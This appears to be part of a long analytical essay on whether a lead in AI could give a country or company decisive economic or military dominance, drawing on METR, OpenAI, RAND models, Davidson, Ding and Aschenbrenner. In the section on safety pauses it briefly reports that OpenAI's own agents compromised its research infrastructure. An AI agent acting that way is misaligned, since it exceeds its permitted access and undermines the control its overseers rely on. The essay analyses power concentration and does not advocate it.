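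He argued that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered them all. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the entire world. If progress runs 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give as large an advantage as thirty years did then, and if it runs 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would.

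A toy model shows how a project might get that far ahead. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret, and it can use its own secrets plus everything public. The project with the most secrets therefore has more ideas to work with than any single rival, even though the rest of the world may discover far more in total. Having more ideas speeds up its research, so the gap widens.

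Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. Kokotajlo thought one company could keep secrets better than a whole economy, and would only need to do so for a few years. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Kokotajlo imagined the leading AI companies becoming secretive, with the first a year ahead of the second, then six months ahead after some leaks.

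He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. But at a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he thought sufficient.

### Christiano's objections and the replies

Christiano's main objection was that companies sell access to their inventions and spend the revenue on more research, so a project that refuses to sell has less to spend and falls behind. Kokotajlo replied that DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year and surviving on its parent company's money, so a leader could keep its inventions to itself for a few years. Under further questioning he conceded much of the point. If AI makes the economy grow very fast, an investor rich enough to fund the leading project one year may be relatively poor the next, unless the project earns its share of the boom. He thought a government could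 avoid this problem by taxing the whole economy to pay for a secret project.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that a company can sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. This helps Kokotajlo's case because the leader can earn money while hoarding its methods. Distillation has since weakened the point, because a model's answers help rivals copy the model in a way that search results do not. A leader that keeps its best model for internal use avoids this but gives up the revenue from selling access to it.

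The two also disagreed about what drives AI research. Christiano emphasised computing power, and argued that a project with more of it than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, making it more like a group of states than a company. Kokotajlo gave more weight to a few gifted people exchanging ideas. By 2026 the evidence favoured Christiano on this point, since computing power is the main thing followers can't copy.

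Other commenters criticized the analogies. One noted that a project spending a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to match it, whereas the great powers of 1910 were already large. Another argued that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel if it had fought in 1910, because its reserves were too small and the industry of the time couldn't have supplied it. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right.

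Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do it.

### Ideas and months

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because of a flaw that none of the commenters had found. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares two projects that keep all their research private to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If most of the leader's progress comes from it, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

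Suppose a leader has 100 secret ideas and a follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is one year ahead. Public research then speeds up until the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, while the leader doubles its secret ideas to 200. The leader's advantage in ideas has grown, but the follower now needs only about ten weeks to catch up. To stay a year ahead, the leader would have needed 1,000 secret ideas.

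Whether faster progress favours the leader therefore depends on whether the leader makes a large share of that progress itself and keeps it secret. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He offered no calculation for that figure.

The review doesn't settle whether power depends on the lead in ideas or the lead in time. When a commenter asked about this, Kokotajlo admitted that his model was "a bit janky" and that a better one might use the lead in ideas. In a war, how many months a rival is behind may matter less than what the leader's weapons can do in those months.

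### How much AI already speeds up research

The best evidence on the loop comes from Anthropic. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), over eleven weeks METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

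METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Most of the tests used tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

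Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the company planned to list on the stock market two weeks later at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR took no payment, but outsiders can't check its explanation of the speed-up. Anthropic said the removed material "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, a leading company is now keeping ideas about how to automate research to itself, as Kokotajlo expected.

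*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the removed evidence.

A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double in speed. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate of the required speedup to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

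Cotra treats this as alarming, because a loop that has come this far could compound and produce superintelligence within a year. But in her formula, progress speeds up much less than labour grows. If computing power and better methods contributed equally to past progress, a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the overall rate. Quadrupling it requires methods to improve 7 times as fast, which takes 49 times the labour, even if new ideas don't get harder to find. The formula doesn't predict whether the loop will compound, because that depends on how much AI labour grows. A 49-fold increase may well happen, since developers can run more copies of a model and the models keep improving.

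Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. Six weeks after he wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, METR reported some. That finding weakens this part of his argument but not the rest, because progress can double once and then level off. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, also accepts that AI improves AI but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. He expects two or perhaps three companies to have the best models and the resources to build the next ones. If so, the loop might widen the gap between these companies and everyone else without producing a single winner.

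METR's finding isn't evidence that Anthropic is pulling away from its strongest rivals. Anthropic's research was running at about double speed in the autumn, when the company briefly lost first place to Google. Either the acceleration is too recent to show in the rankings, or the other leading companies have sped up as well.

### Research tasks that agents complete alone

OpenAI's own figures suggest that AI has begun to do AI research. *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 working days of activity for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the people's working time. OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

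OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finish research tasks without help. By its estimates, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

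These rates apply only to the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Researchers probably delegate harder work as they gain confidence, so the figures may understate the improvement. On the other hand, OpenAI estimates the length of each task, and its September report used an AI classifier to decide whether an agent had succeeded. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still decided which ideas to pursue, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

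AI does a large and growing share of AI research, and at Anthropic it has probably sped up progress, but people still direct the work. Forethought's r applies to a later stage, in which AI does all of the research. Until then, the tasks that still need people limit how much research as a whole can speed up.

### What slows the loop

Suppose AI makes 80 percent of research work ten times faster and has no effect on the rest. A project that took 100 days then takes 28, with 8 for the automated part and 20 for the rest, so research as a whole goes only about 3.6 times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, the project would still need 20 days. For this reason, OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. But a task stops being a bottleneck once AI learns to do it, and the success rates are rising quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger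 also known as thezvi, stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The limit on computing power for experiments is harder to overcome. AI researchers can propose a thousand ideas in a day, but testing them takes chips, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Better AI can choose its experiments more carefully and learn more from each. A shortage of chips slows the loop only a little if AI can largely replace experiments with thought, but if every advance needs a large test, progress can hardly go faster than the supply of chips allows. Forethought's estimates of r depend heavily on which of these cases is closer to the truth, and no developer has published an experiment that settles the question.

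Some delays are physical. A large training run can take months, and faster researchers can shorten it only by finding a more efficient method or accepting a smaller model. Chip factories and power stations take years to build. AI research that improves only software can continue for a while without new ones, but the leader must eventually add hardware or face diminishing returns. A follower with better access to electricity and factories might then catch up.

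Safety measures can also slow the leader. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. In August it restricted work on Astra, its strongest model, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power assigned to the analysed training experiments with Astra-class models fell by a further 59 percent within a week, and researchers moved about 85 percent of the freed computing power to other models. A leader only weeks ahead could lose its position through one such pause, which gives it a reason to avoid pausing.

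### Other routes beyond AGI

Self-improvement is only one way to get from AGI to superintelligence. Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, lists four in his essay *What comes after AGI?* (November 2026): larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement (the loop described above). He expects the routes to compound, so a company would not have to choose between them.

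They don't all favour the same actor. Larger models favour whoever has the most chips, and so does coordination if the benefit comes from running many agents at once. Both could turn a lead in money and hardware into a lead in AI even if r were below 1. It is harder to predict whom a new paradigm would favour. If it spread as quickly as reasoning models did, it would not protect the leader for long. A follower might even find it first, and the established leader would then have spent years perfecting an obsolete method. The discoverer's lead would depend largely on whether it could use the new method to find the next one before anyone else worked out how it made the discovery.

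## Whether a technical lead becomes economic dominance

A country with the best AI becomes richer only if its firms put that AI to work. Premise 4 is that a technical lead turns into economic or military dominance. The economic part can be false even if the first three premises are true, because the leader may lack the chips to run its AI at scale or its firms may be slow to adopt it. It can also be true when the technical lead is small. DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best American models in January 2025, but a country that matches a model still needs the data centres to run it for a whole economy.

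In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), written for the research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma models when a temporary technical lead fades and when economic feedback makes it decisive.

### Two economies and the gaps between them

Sytsma models a leading bloc and a following one, each of which could be a country or an alliance. Both make one all-purpose good from capital and labour, and AI can do any job a person can. A shortage of workers therefore no longer limits output, as long as a bloc has the hardware to run more AI.

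He tracks four gaps between the blocs. The technology gap is the difference in how productive each worker is, human or AI. The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI labour the two economies use. The hardware gap covers chips, data centres and electricity, and the capital gap covers all other buildings and machines. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's figure divided by the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader's figure is twice as large, and 4.6 means it is a hundred times as large.

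With T for the technology gap, D for deployment and H for hardware, and Latin letters in place of Sytsma's Greek ones, the two main equations are:

dT/dt = f + s × T + b × min(D, H)

dD/dt = g + u × T − e × D − k × max(0, D − H)

The left side of each equation is the yearly change in the gap. In the first equation, f is a temporary research advantage that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The term s is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. If s is negative, the follower copies and catches up, and a value of −0.14 halves the gap in about five years. If s is positive, the gap widens by itself because better AI helps to build still better AI. The term b represents learning from use, in which firms that use AI produce data and experience that improve it. This learning requires hardware to run the AI on, so b multiplies the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware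 gap.

In the second equation, g is a temporary advantage in deployment, u is the extra use that better technology attracts, and e is how fast the follower catches up in adoption. The last term, with strength k, slows the leader only when its lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware.

The hardware gap grows if the leader spends its higher income on chips and data centres, and shrinks otherwise. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap. If they respond slowly, the income gap is only 70 percent of that sum at first, and reaches the full sum as the leader builds more factories and machines.

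### Three ways for a lead to grow

The simplest route from a technical lead to economic dominance is an intelligence explosion, which in these equations means a positive s. The gap then always grows eventually, no matter how fast the follower catches up in adoption.

A lead can also grow when s is negative. In what Sytsma calls the deployment flywheel, widespread use improves the technology, and better technology attracts more use. The lead grows if b × u exceeds the product of the two catch-up rates, −s and e. Suppose the follower closes both the technology gap and the deployment gap at 15 percent a year, so the product of the catch-up rates is 0.0225. If b and u are each 0.2, their product is 0.04, and the lead grows even though the follower keeps copying.

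A shortage of chips soon limits the flywheel, and the outcome then depends on how much the leader reinvests in hardware. The leader spends part of its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more. Suppose b is 0.5, technology leads erode at 15 percent a year and hardware leads at 20 percent. Under Sytsma's condition for quick investment, the loop sustains itself only if hardware spending responds to the income gap at a rate of about 0.046 a year, which on his scale means devoting nearly 5 percent of GDP to AI infrastructure. He puts worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 at about $410 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of world output. With these values, the loop would need more than ten times that share of output.

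### The 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges and counted how many led to a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that gap. It could then spend ten times the follower's entire output on hardware every year using only a tenth of its own income.

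| Length of head start | Converge, quick investment | 100-fold gap, quick investment | Converge, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of the runs converge, however long the head start. Whether the gap grows depends mostly on the feedback terms, but a longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely.

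Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold mark, 1,942 (96 percent) had an intelligence explosion. Hardware reinvestment drove another 80, and the flywheel alone drove two. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one, though some runs with an explosion took only three.

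In 28 percent of the runs, the two economies neither converged nor reached the mark. Sytsma classes these runs as divergent because the equations push the economies apart, but after 20 years the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer. A follower that close can still invest, compete and arm itself. Roughly half the simulations therefore end in overwhelming dominance, and the other half end at or near parity or with a lead that is modest on average.

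### Why so many runs explode

Sytsma draws s evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values make up 62.5 percent of that range, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assume that AI progress reinforces itself and favours the leader. About 78 percent of those runs reach a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500. The 96 percent figure therefore doesn't show how likely an intelligence explosion is. Sytsma doesn't claim that it does, but he goes too far in concluding from the same runs that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". Most of the extreme results depend on a positive s, for which he finds no historical precedent.

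The lower end of the range comes from studies of how fast the value of research decays. For the upper end, Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He takes from Forethought's researchers the idea that automated research could make this three to six times as fast, and chooses four, which adds three times the original rate. He assumes that only the leader has automated research, that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, and that rivals never recover a quarter of the leader's gain from the speed-up:

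0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.5. For the half, he cites evidence that better algorithms account for 40 to 60 percent of frontier progress, but he has no comparable evidence for the quarter.

If rivals recover all but a twentieth of the gain, the upper end of the range for s is 0.05 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.105. The range then runs from −0.30 to 0.105, and only 26 percent of draws are positive. Even if those draws produced extreme gaps as often as before, about 24 percent of all runs would reach the 100-fold mark, down from 51 percent. The actual share would be lower, because the remaining explosions would be much weaker. The estimate could also be too low, since a sixfold speed-up would put the upper end at 0.88 if rivals failed to recover the original quarter of the gain.

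The calculation and the equation also use different units. The calculation yields the amount by which the technology gap grows each year, but in the equation s multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the gap is exactly 1, which means that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. Suppose the head start leaves a gap of 0.25, so that the leader's technology is 28 percent better. With s at 0.5, the gap at first grows much more slowly than 0.53 a year. After 20 years, the gap is 22,000 times its original size, and the ratio between the two technologies has more than 2,000 digits. Sytsma acknowledges that the gap would level off at a large but finite size if followers caught up faster the further they fell behind, but his equations don't include this effect.

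Dominance is still possible after correcting the units. If the technology gap really grew by 0.53 every year, it would pass 100-fold in about nine years, compared with 44 years at 0.105 a year. The outcome depends on the share of the gain that rivals never recover, which is the number with the least evidence behind it.

That share would be zero if rivals automated their own research a little later and gained the same speed-up. Everyone's software would then improve at 5.6 logarithmic points a year, and a follower four months behind would trail by 1.9 points. If half of that gap counts, the leader's technology would be, and would stay, about 2.5 times as good. The 2026 evidence on AI models suggests this kind of constant lag, which would give the leader a valuable advantage that does not compound.

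### A follower that fights back

Sytsma also tests what a follower can achieve if it waits to act until the leader is five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower tries to cut the leader off from advanced chips and supplies for new data centres, which is possible only if the leader depends on the follower or its friends for some of them. The strong version lowers learning from use and hardware reinvestment by 30 percent, worsens the effect of chip shortages, and reduces s by 0.06. It prevents the 100-fold gap in 92.8 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 11.5 percent of the cases with one. In the remaining explosive cases, it delays the gap by an average of 1.3 years.

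The milder policy, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Even its strong version prevents only 19.3 percent of the non-explosive gaps and 0.8 percent of the explosive ones.

These figures partly reflect how Sytsma defined the policies. Cutting s by 0.06 makes it negative only if it started below 0.06, and values that low make up about an eighth of its positive range. He does not model a follower that steals the leader's AI or automates its own research, either of which would affect the technology gap more directly than a chip embargo. The 92.8 percent figure is also less reliable than it looks because it comes from only about 80 runs.

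He concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. In explosive cases, strong denial works about 25 percent of the time if the follower starts early, so timing helps. In the other cases, force matters at least as much as timing. At the same fivefold gap, weak denial succeeds 30 percent of the time and strong denial more than three times as often. A government that took his conclusion literally might act early with a weak policy when it still had time for a strong one.

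Some of the simplifications matter less than others. If people remain necessary for some tasks, each extra AI worker adds less and the income gap opens more slowly, but Sytsma finds that it can still open. Omitting alliances and trade in goods is more serious. A follower that buys the leader's AI services also gets richer, and several followers together may have a larger economy than the leader.

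### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone. Trade and alliances are central to the paper, and he calls his conclusions "lightly held".

When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson argues that AGI could make growth accelerate, because an economy could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output. He concedes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. In the equation he uses for illustration, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t) at time t, where k is a constant, so a larger economy grows at a faster rate simply because it is larger.

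Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output, the rest of the world has 40 percent, and the two do not trade. The larger bloc's share rises to 67 percent by the time it has doubled in size, 86 percent when it has grown tenfold, and 98 percent when it has grown a hundredfold. It never needs better technology than its rival, so Davidson's argument could work even if premise 3 were false and every country had the same AI.

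The leader needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the others can trade among themselves and form the larger bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 percent. An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's gives roughly that figure, though a 25 percent share can't itself rise eightfold. America and its allies already have more than half.

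No country makes everything it needs, and the supply chain for advanced chips alone runs through several. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and might recover within weeks or months if growth were fast enough. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to win better terms.

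The objection he takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a lot by selling its services to, say, German manufacturers. The AI would teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. If several American companies competed, the Germans might keep most of the profit. To prevent that, the American government would have to forbid sales that make Americans richer.

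Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He expects much of it to spread by default. He thinks the most likely exception is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to keep authoritarian countries behind. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also try to stop the spread. Members of a bloc might hesitate, because if 51 percent of the world can leave the other 49 percent behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. He thinks that a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and that a single country's government could forbid such a split.

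Even a large lead would end once the leader reached the limits of technology and the others caught up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that took 90 percent of the solar system's energy would no longer need better technology to stay ahead. He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take nearly all the resources in space.

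He also considers whether a single company could become dominant. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up, its factories and robots would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates one doubling a year just after AGI. He later added that the relevant moment is after an intelligence explosion in software, when faster doubling is more plausible, but he still thinks a company is unlikely to manage it. Its own government would also have strong reason to intervene long before the nine months were over.

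### Invention and adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a professor at George Washington University, doubts that the country with the best technology is the most likely to gain power. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, have uses in almost every industry. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, summarises the book as arguing that countries rise by adopting such a technology broadly, rather than by dominating a few leading industries. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says that a technology affects the balance of power only when it reaches its potential users, which for a general-purpose technology include nearly every sector.

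Sytsma's equations show how this could work with AI. When investment responds quickly, a country's income per person is proportional to the quality of its technology multiplied by the human and AI labour available per person. Suppose one country's technology is 20 percent better than its rival's, but it has one AI worker for every five people while the rival has three. If each AI worker is as productive as a person, the leader's relative income per person is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 and the rival's is 1 × 1.6 = 1.6. The rival is about 11 percent richer per person despite its worse technology.

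The example supports Ding only while the technical gap is small. If the first country's technology were twice as good, it would be 50 percent richer than its rival even with so little AI in use. Ding drew his lesson from earlier technologies, none of which could improve itself. His thesis is strongest if frontier models stay within months of each other, as they did in 2026, because differences in adoption are then likely to exceed differences in quality.

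Adoption also causes harms that a count of AI workers leaves out. RAND (2026) distinguishes the race to adopt AI across the economy from the race to develop AGI, and warns that the value of AI depends on what remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that adopts unreliable systems faster than it can secure them may gain less than a slower one.

### How quickly economies adopt AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also focus on adoption, which they expect to be slow. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that transformative effects would take decades. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), divides the process into four steps: developers create a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model speeds up only the first step. American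 air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

They stress that "deployment is not diffusion", because a product can reach hundreds of millions of people who hardly use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. In a 2024 survey, 12 percent of American doctors said they consulted a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Narayanan notes in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

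These figures are old, and some reflect barriers that fell quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to select them automatically, without anyone reorganising a workplace. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to their choice of measures, and argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Working hours are an especially poor measure of agents that run unattended. A survey of people's time would miss almost all the work that agents do at OpenAI, for example. But OpenAI's researchers build AI, so their experience is a poor guide to how fast a hospital or a steelworks will change.

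Sytsma bases his range for how quickly a follower catches up in adoption on smartphones, which went from 10 to 50 percent of users in four years. Buying a phone is much easier than reorganising a firm, so this probably overstates the speed of adoption. Slower adoption wouldn't necessarily stop the lead from growing, though. If it halves both the rate at which better AI attracts use and the rate at which the follower catches up in using it, both sides of the flywheel's condition halve, so a lead that would have grown still grows but takes longer to become extreme. That gives the follower more time to copy the technology or build its own data centres.

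Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most vulnerable to self-improving AI. They argue that self-improvement would not remove the obstacles outside the lab, because an AI cannot change regulators or customers' habits by improving its own code. But they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. Since then, METR has found that AI is probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This is evidence about the first of Narayanan and Kapoor's four steps, but it doesn't show that the other three have become faster. Enough AI labour might bypass some of those steps, for example by starting new firms that have no old habits to change.

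### Where the disagreement is about facts

The most important dispute is over how much of a leader's progress its rivals can reproduce. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. If that remains true, Sytsma's figure of a quarter is far too high. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects the opposite once AI does the research. No human employee would then know the secrets, so rivals would have nobody to bribe or recruit, and a leader with more advanced AI would be harder to hack. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

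Followers have so far kept matching released models within months, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view. But this happened while people directed the research at the leading companies, and the commenter expects that to change. Even then, if a leader sold access to its model, rivals could distil it by training on its outputs, and a leader that sold nothing would struggle to turn its lead into income.

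It is also unclear whether widespread use makes AI itself much better, as the flywheel and the reinvestment loop both require. Sytsma found no precedent from which to estimate b, so he let it vary from 0 to 1. Narayanan argues that AI increasingly has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows invention, and *Lab vs. Life* asks whether anyone can develop AGI without extensive use in the real world. If AGI does require such use, the country that adopts AI most widely might also come to lead in building it. ChatGPT had about 200 million users a little over a year after its release, but OpenAI was not ahead of its rivals in autumn 2026. That is some evidence against a strong effect, though casual conversations may teach a developer much less than the daily work of a factory or a law firm.

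Sytsma and Ding also differ about China. Sytsma writes that China has proven it can deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale, which could give it an economic advantage even without the best models. Ding argues in an interview with ChinaTalk that China is much worse at spreading technology through its economy than most accounts suggest. China could be good at building data centres but bad at getting ordinary firms to use them. It would then have the hardware for Sytsma's reinvestment loop but not the income to keep it going.

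## Whether a lead becomes military dominance, and what rivals would do

In Sytsma's simulations, overwhelming economic dominance typically takes about ten years even with an intelligence explosion. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks military dominance could come much sooner. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* makes the best-known case for the military half of premise 4, that a technical lead gives its holder the power to defeat any rival.

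### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner first argues that superintelligence would provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, an army with horses and rifles would have tanks within a couple of years, nuclear weapons and supersonic aircraft a couple of years later, and then stealth and precision weapons.

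Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how decisive a technical lead of 20 to 30 years can be. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and held prepared defences, which an attacker normally needs three to five times as many troops to overcome. The American-led coalition had about as many troops as Iraq, or fewer. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's advantage came from guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

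He then argues that such a lead would defeat even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile the enemy has. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks a lead of "mere months" might be enough, because an early superintelligence could hack a rival's forces and shut them down.

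As in Kokotajlo's argument, the result depends on the size of the lead. If military technology advanced at ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years would equal the 20-to-30-year gap in the Gulf War. The best Chinese open models trailed by 4 to 8 months in 2026, which would amount to only 3 to 7 years at the normal pace. For a four-month lead to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance at 60 times the normal pace.

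### From a design to an armed force

The coalition in the Gulf had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a military whose AI designs a better drone would still have to do both.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about much of this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned their papers. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, stresses that producing a new weapon takes factories and thousands of small decisions, and that an army must then make thousands more before it can use the weapon well. People in different parts of the organisations making these decisions have different goals and information, and a cleverer adviser can't remove the resulting conflicts.

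If a weapon takes three years to build and field, and a rival is four months behind at every stage, the leader has the weapon to itself for four months. The rival may have had almost three years' warning before the leader fields it. To keep that advantage for longer, the leader has to produce the weapon faster than its rival as well as design it sooner.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, looked for evidence in the history of electricity, another general-purpose technology. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, more than four decades after the first industrial dynamos, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories.

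Armed forces took about as long. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the Royal Navy had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Submarines, which had few civilian uses, spread much faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet.

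Electricity also changed how much a country could produce. Britain had 154 aircraft at the start of the First World War, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year. Russia pioneered radio jamming in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to benefit fully. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity generation per person until 1930.

Ding and Dafoe therefore expect armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry to gain lasting advantages, and they reject the view that commercial technologies spread quickly and even out military power. Their evidence counts against sudden dominance but is compatible with gradual dominance, possibly by a country that doesn't have the best models.

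One historical case can't settle what AI will do, particularly since AI might help design the factories that use it, which electricity could not. Aschenbrenner also expects robots to build the factories, which would shorten some of these delays. Robots would do less to overcome resistance from officers who oppose a new technology because it weakens their position.

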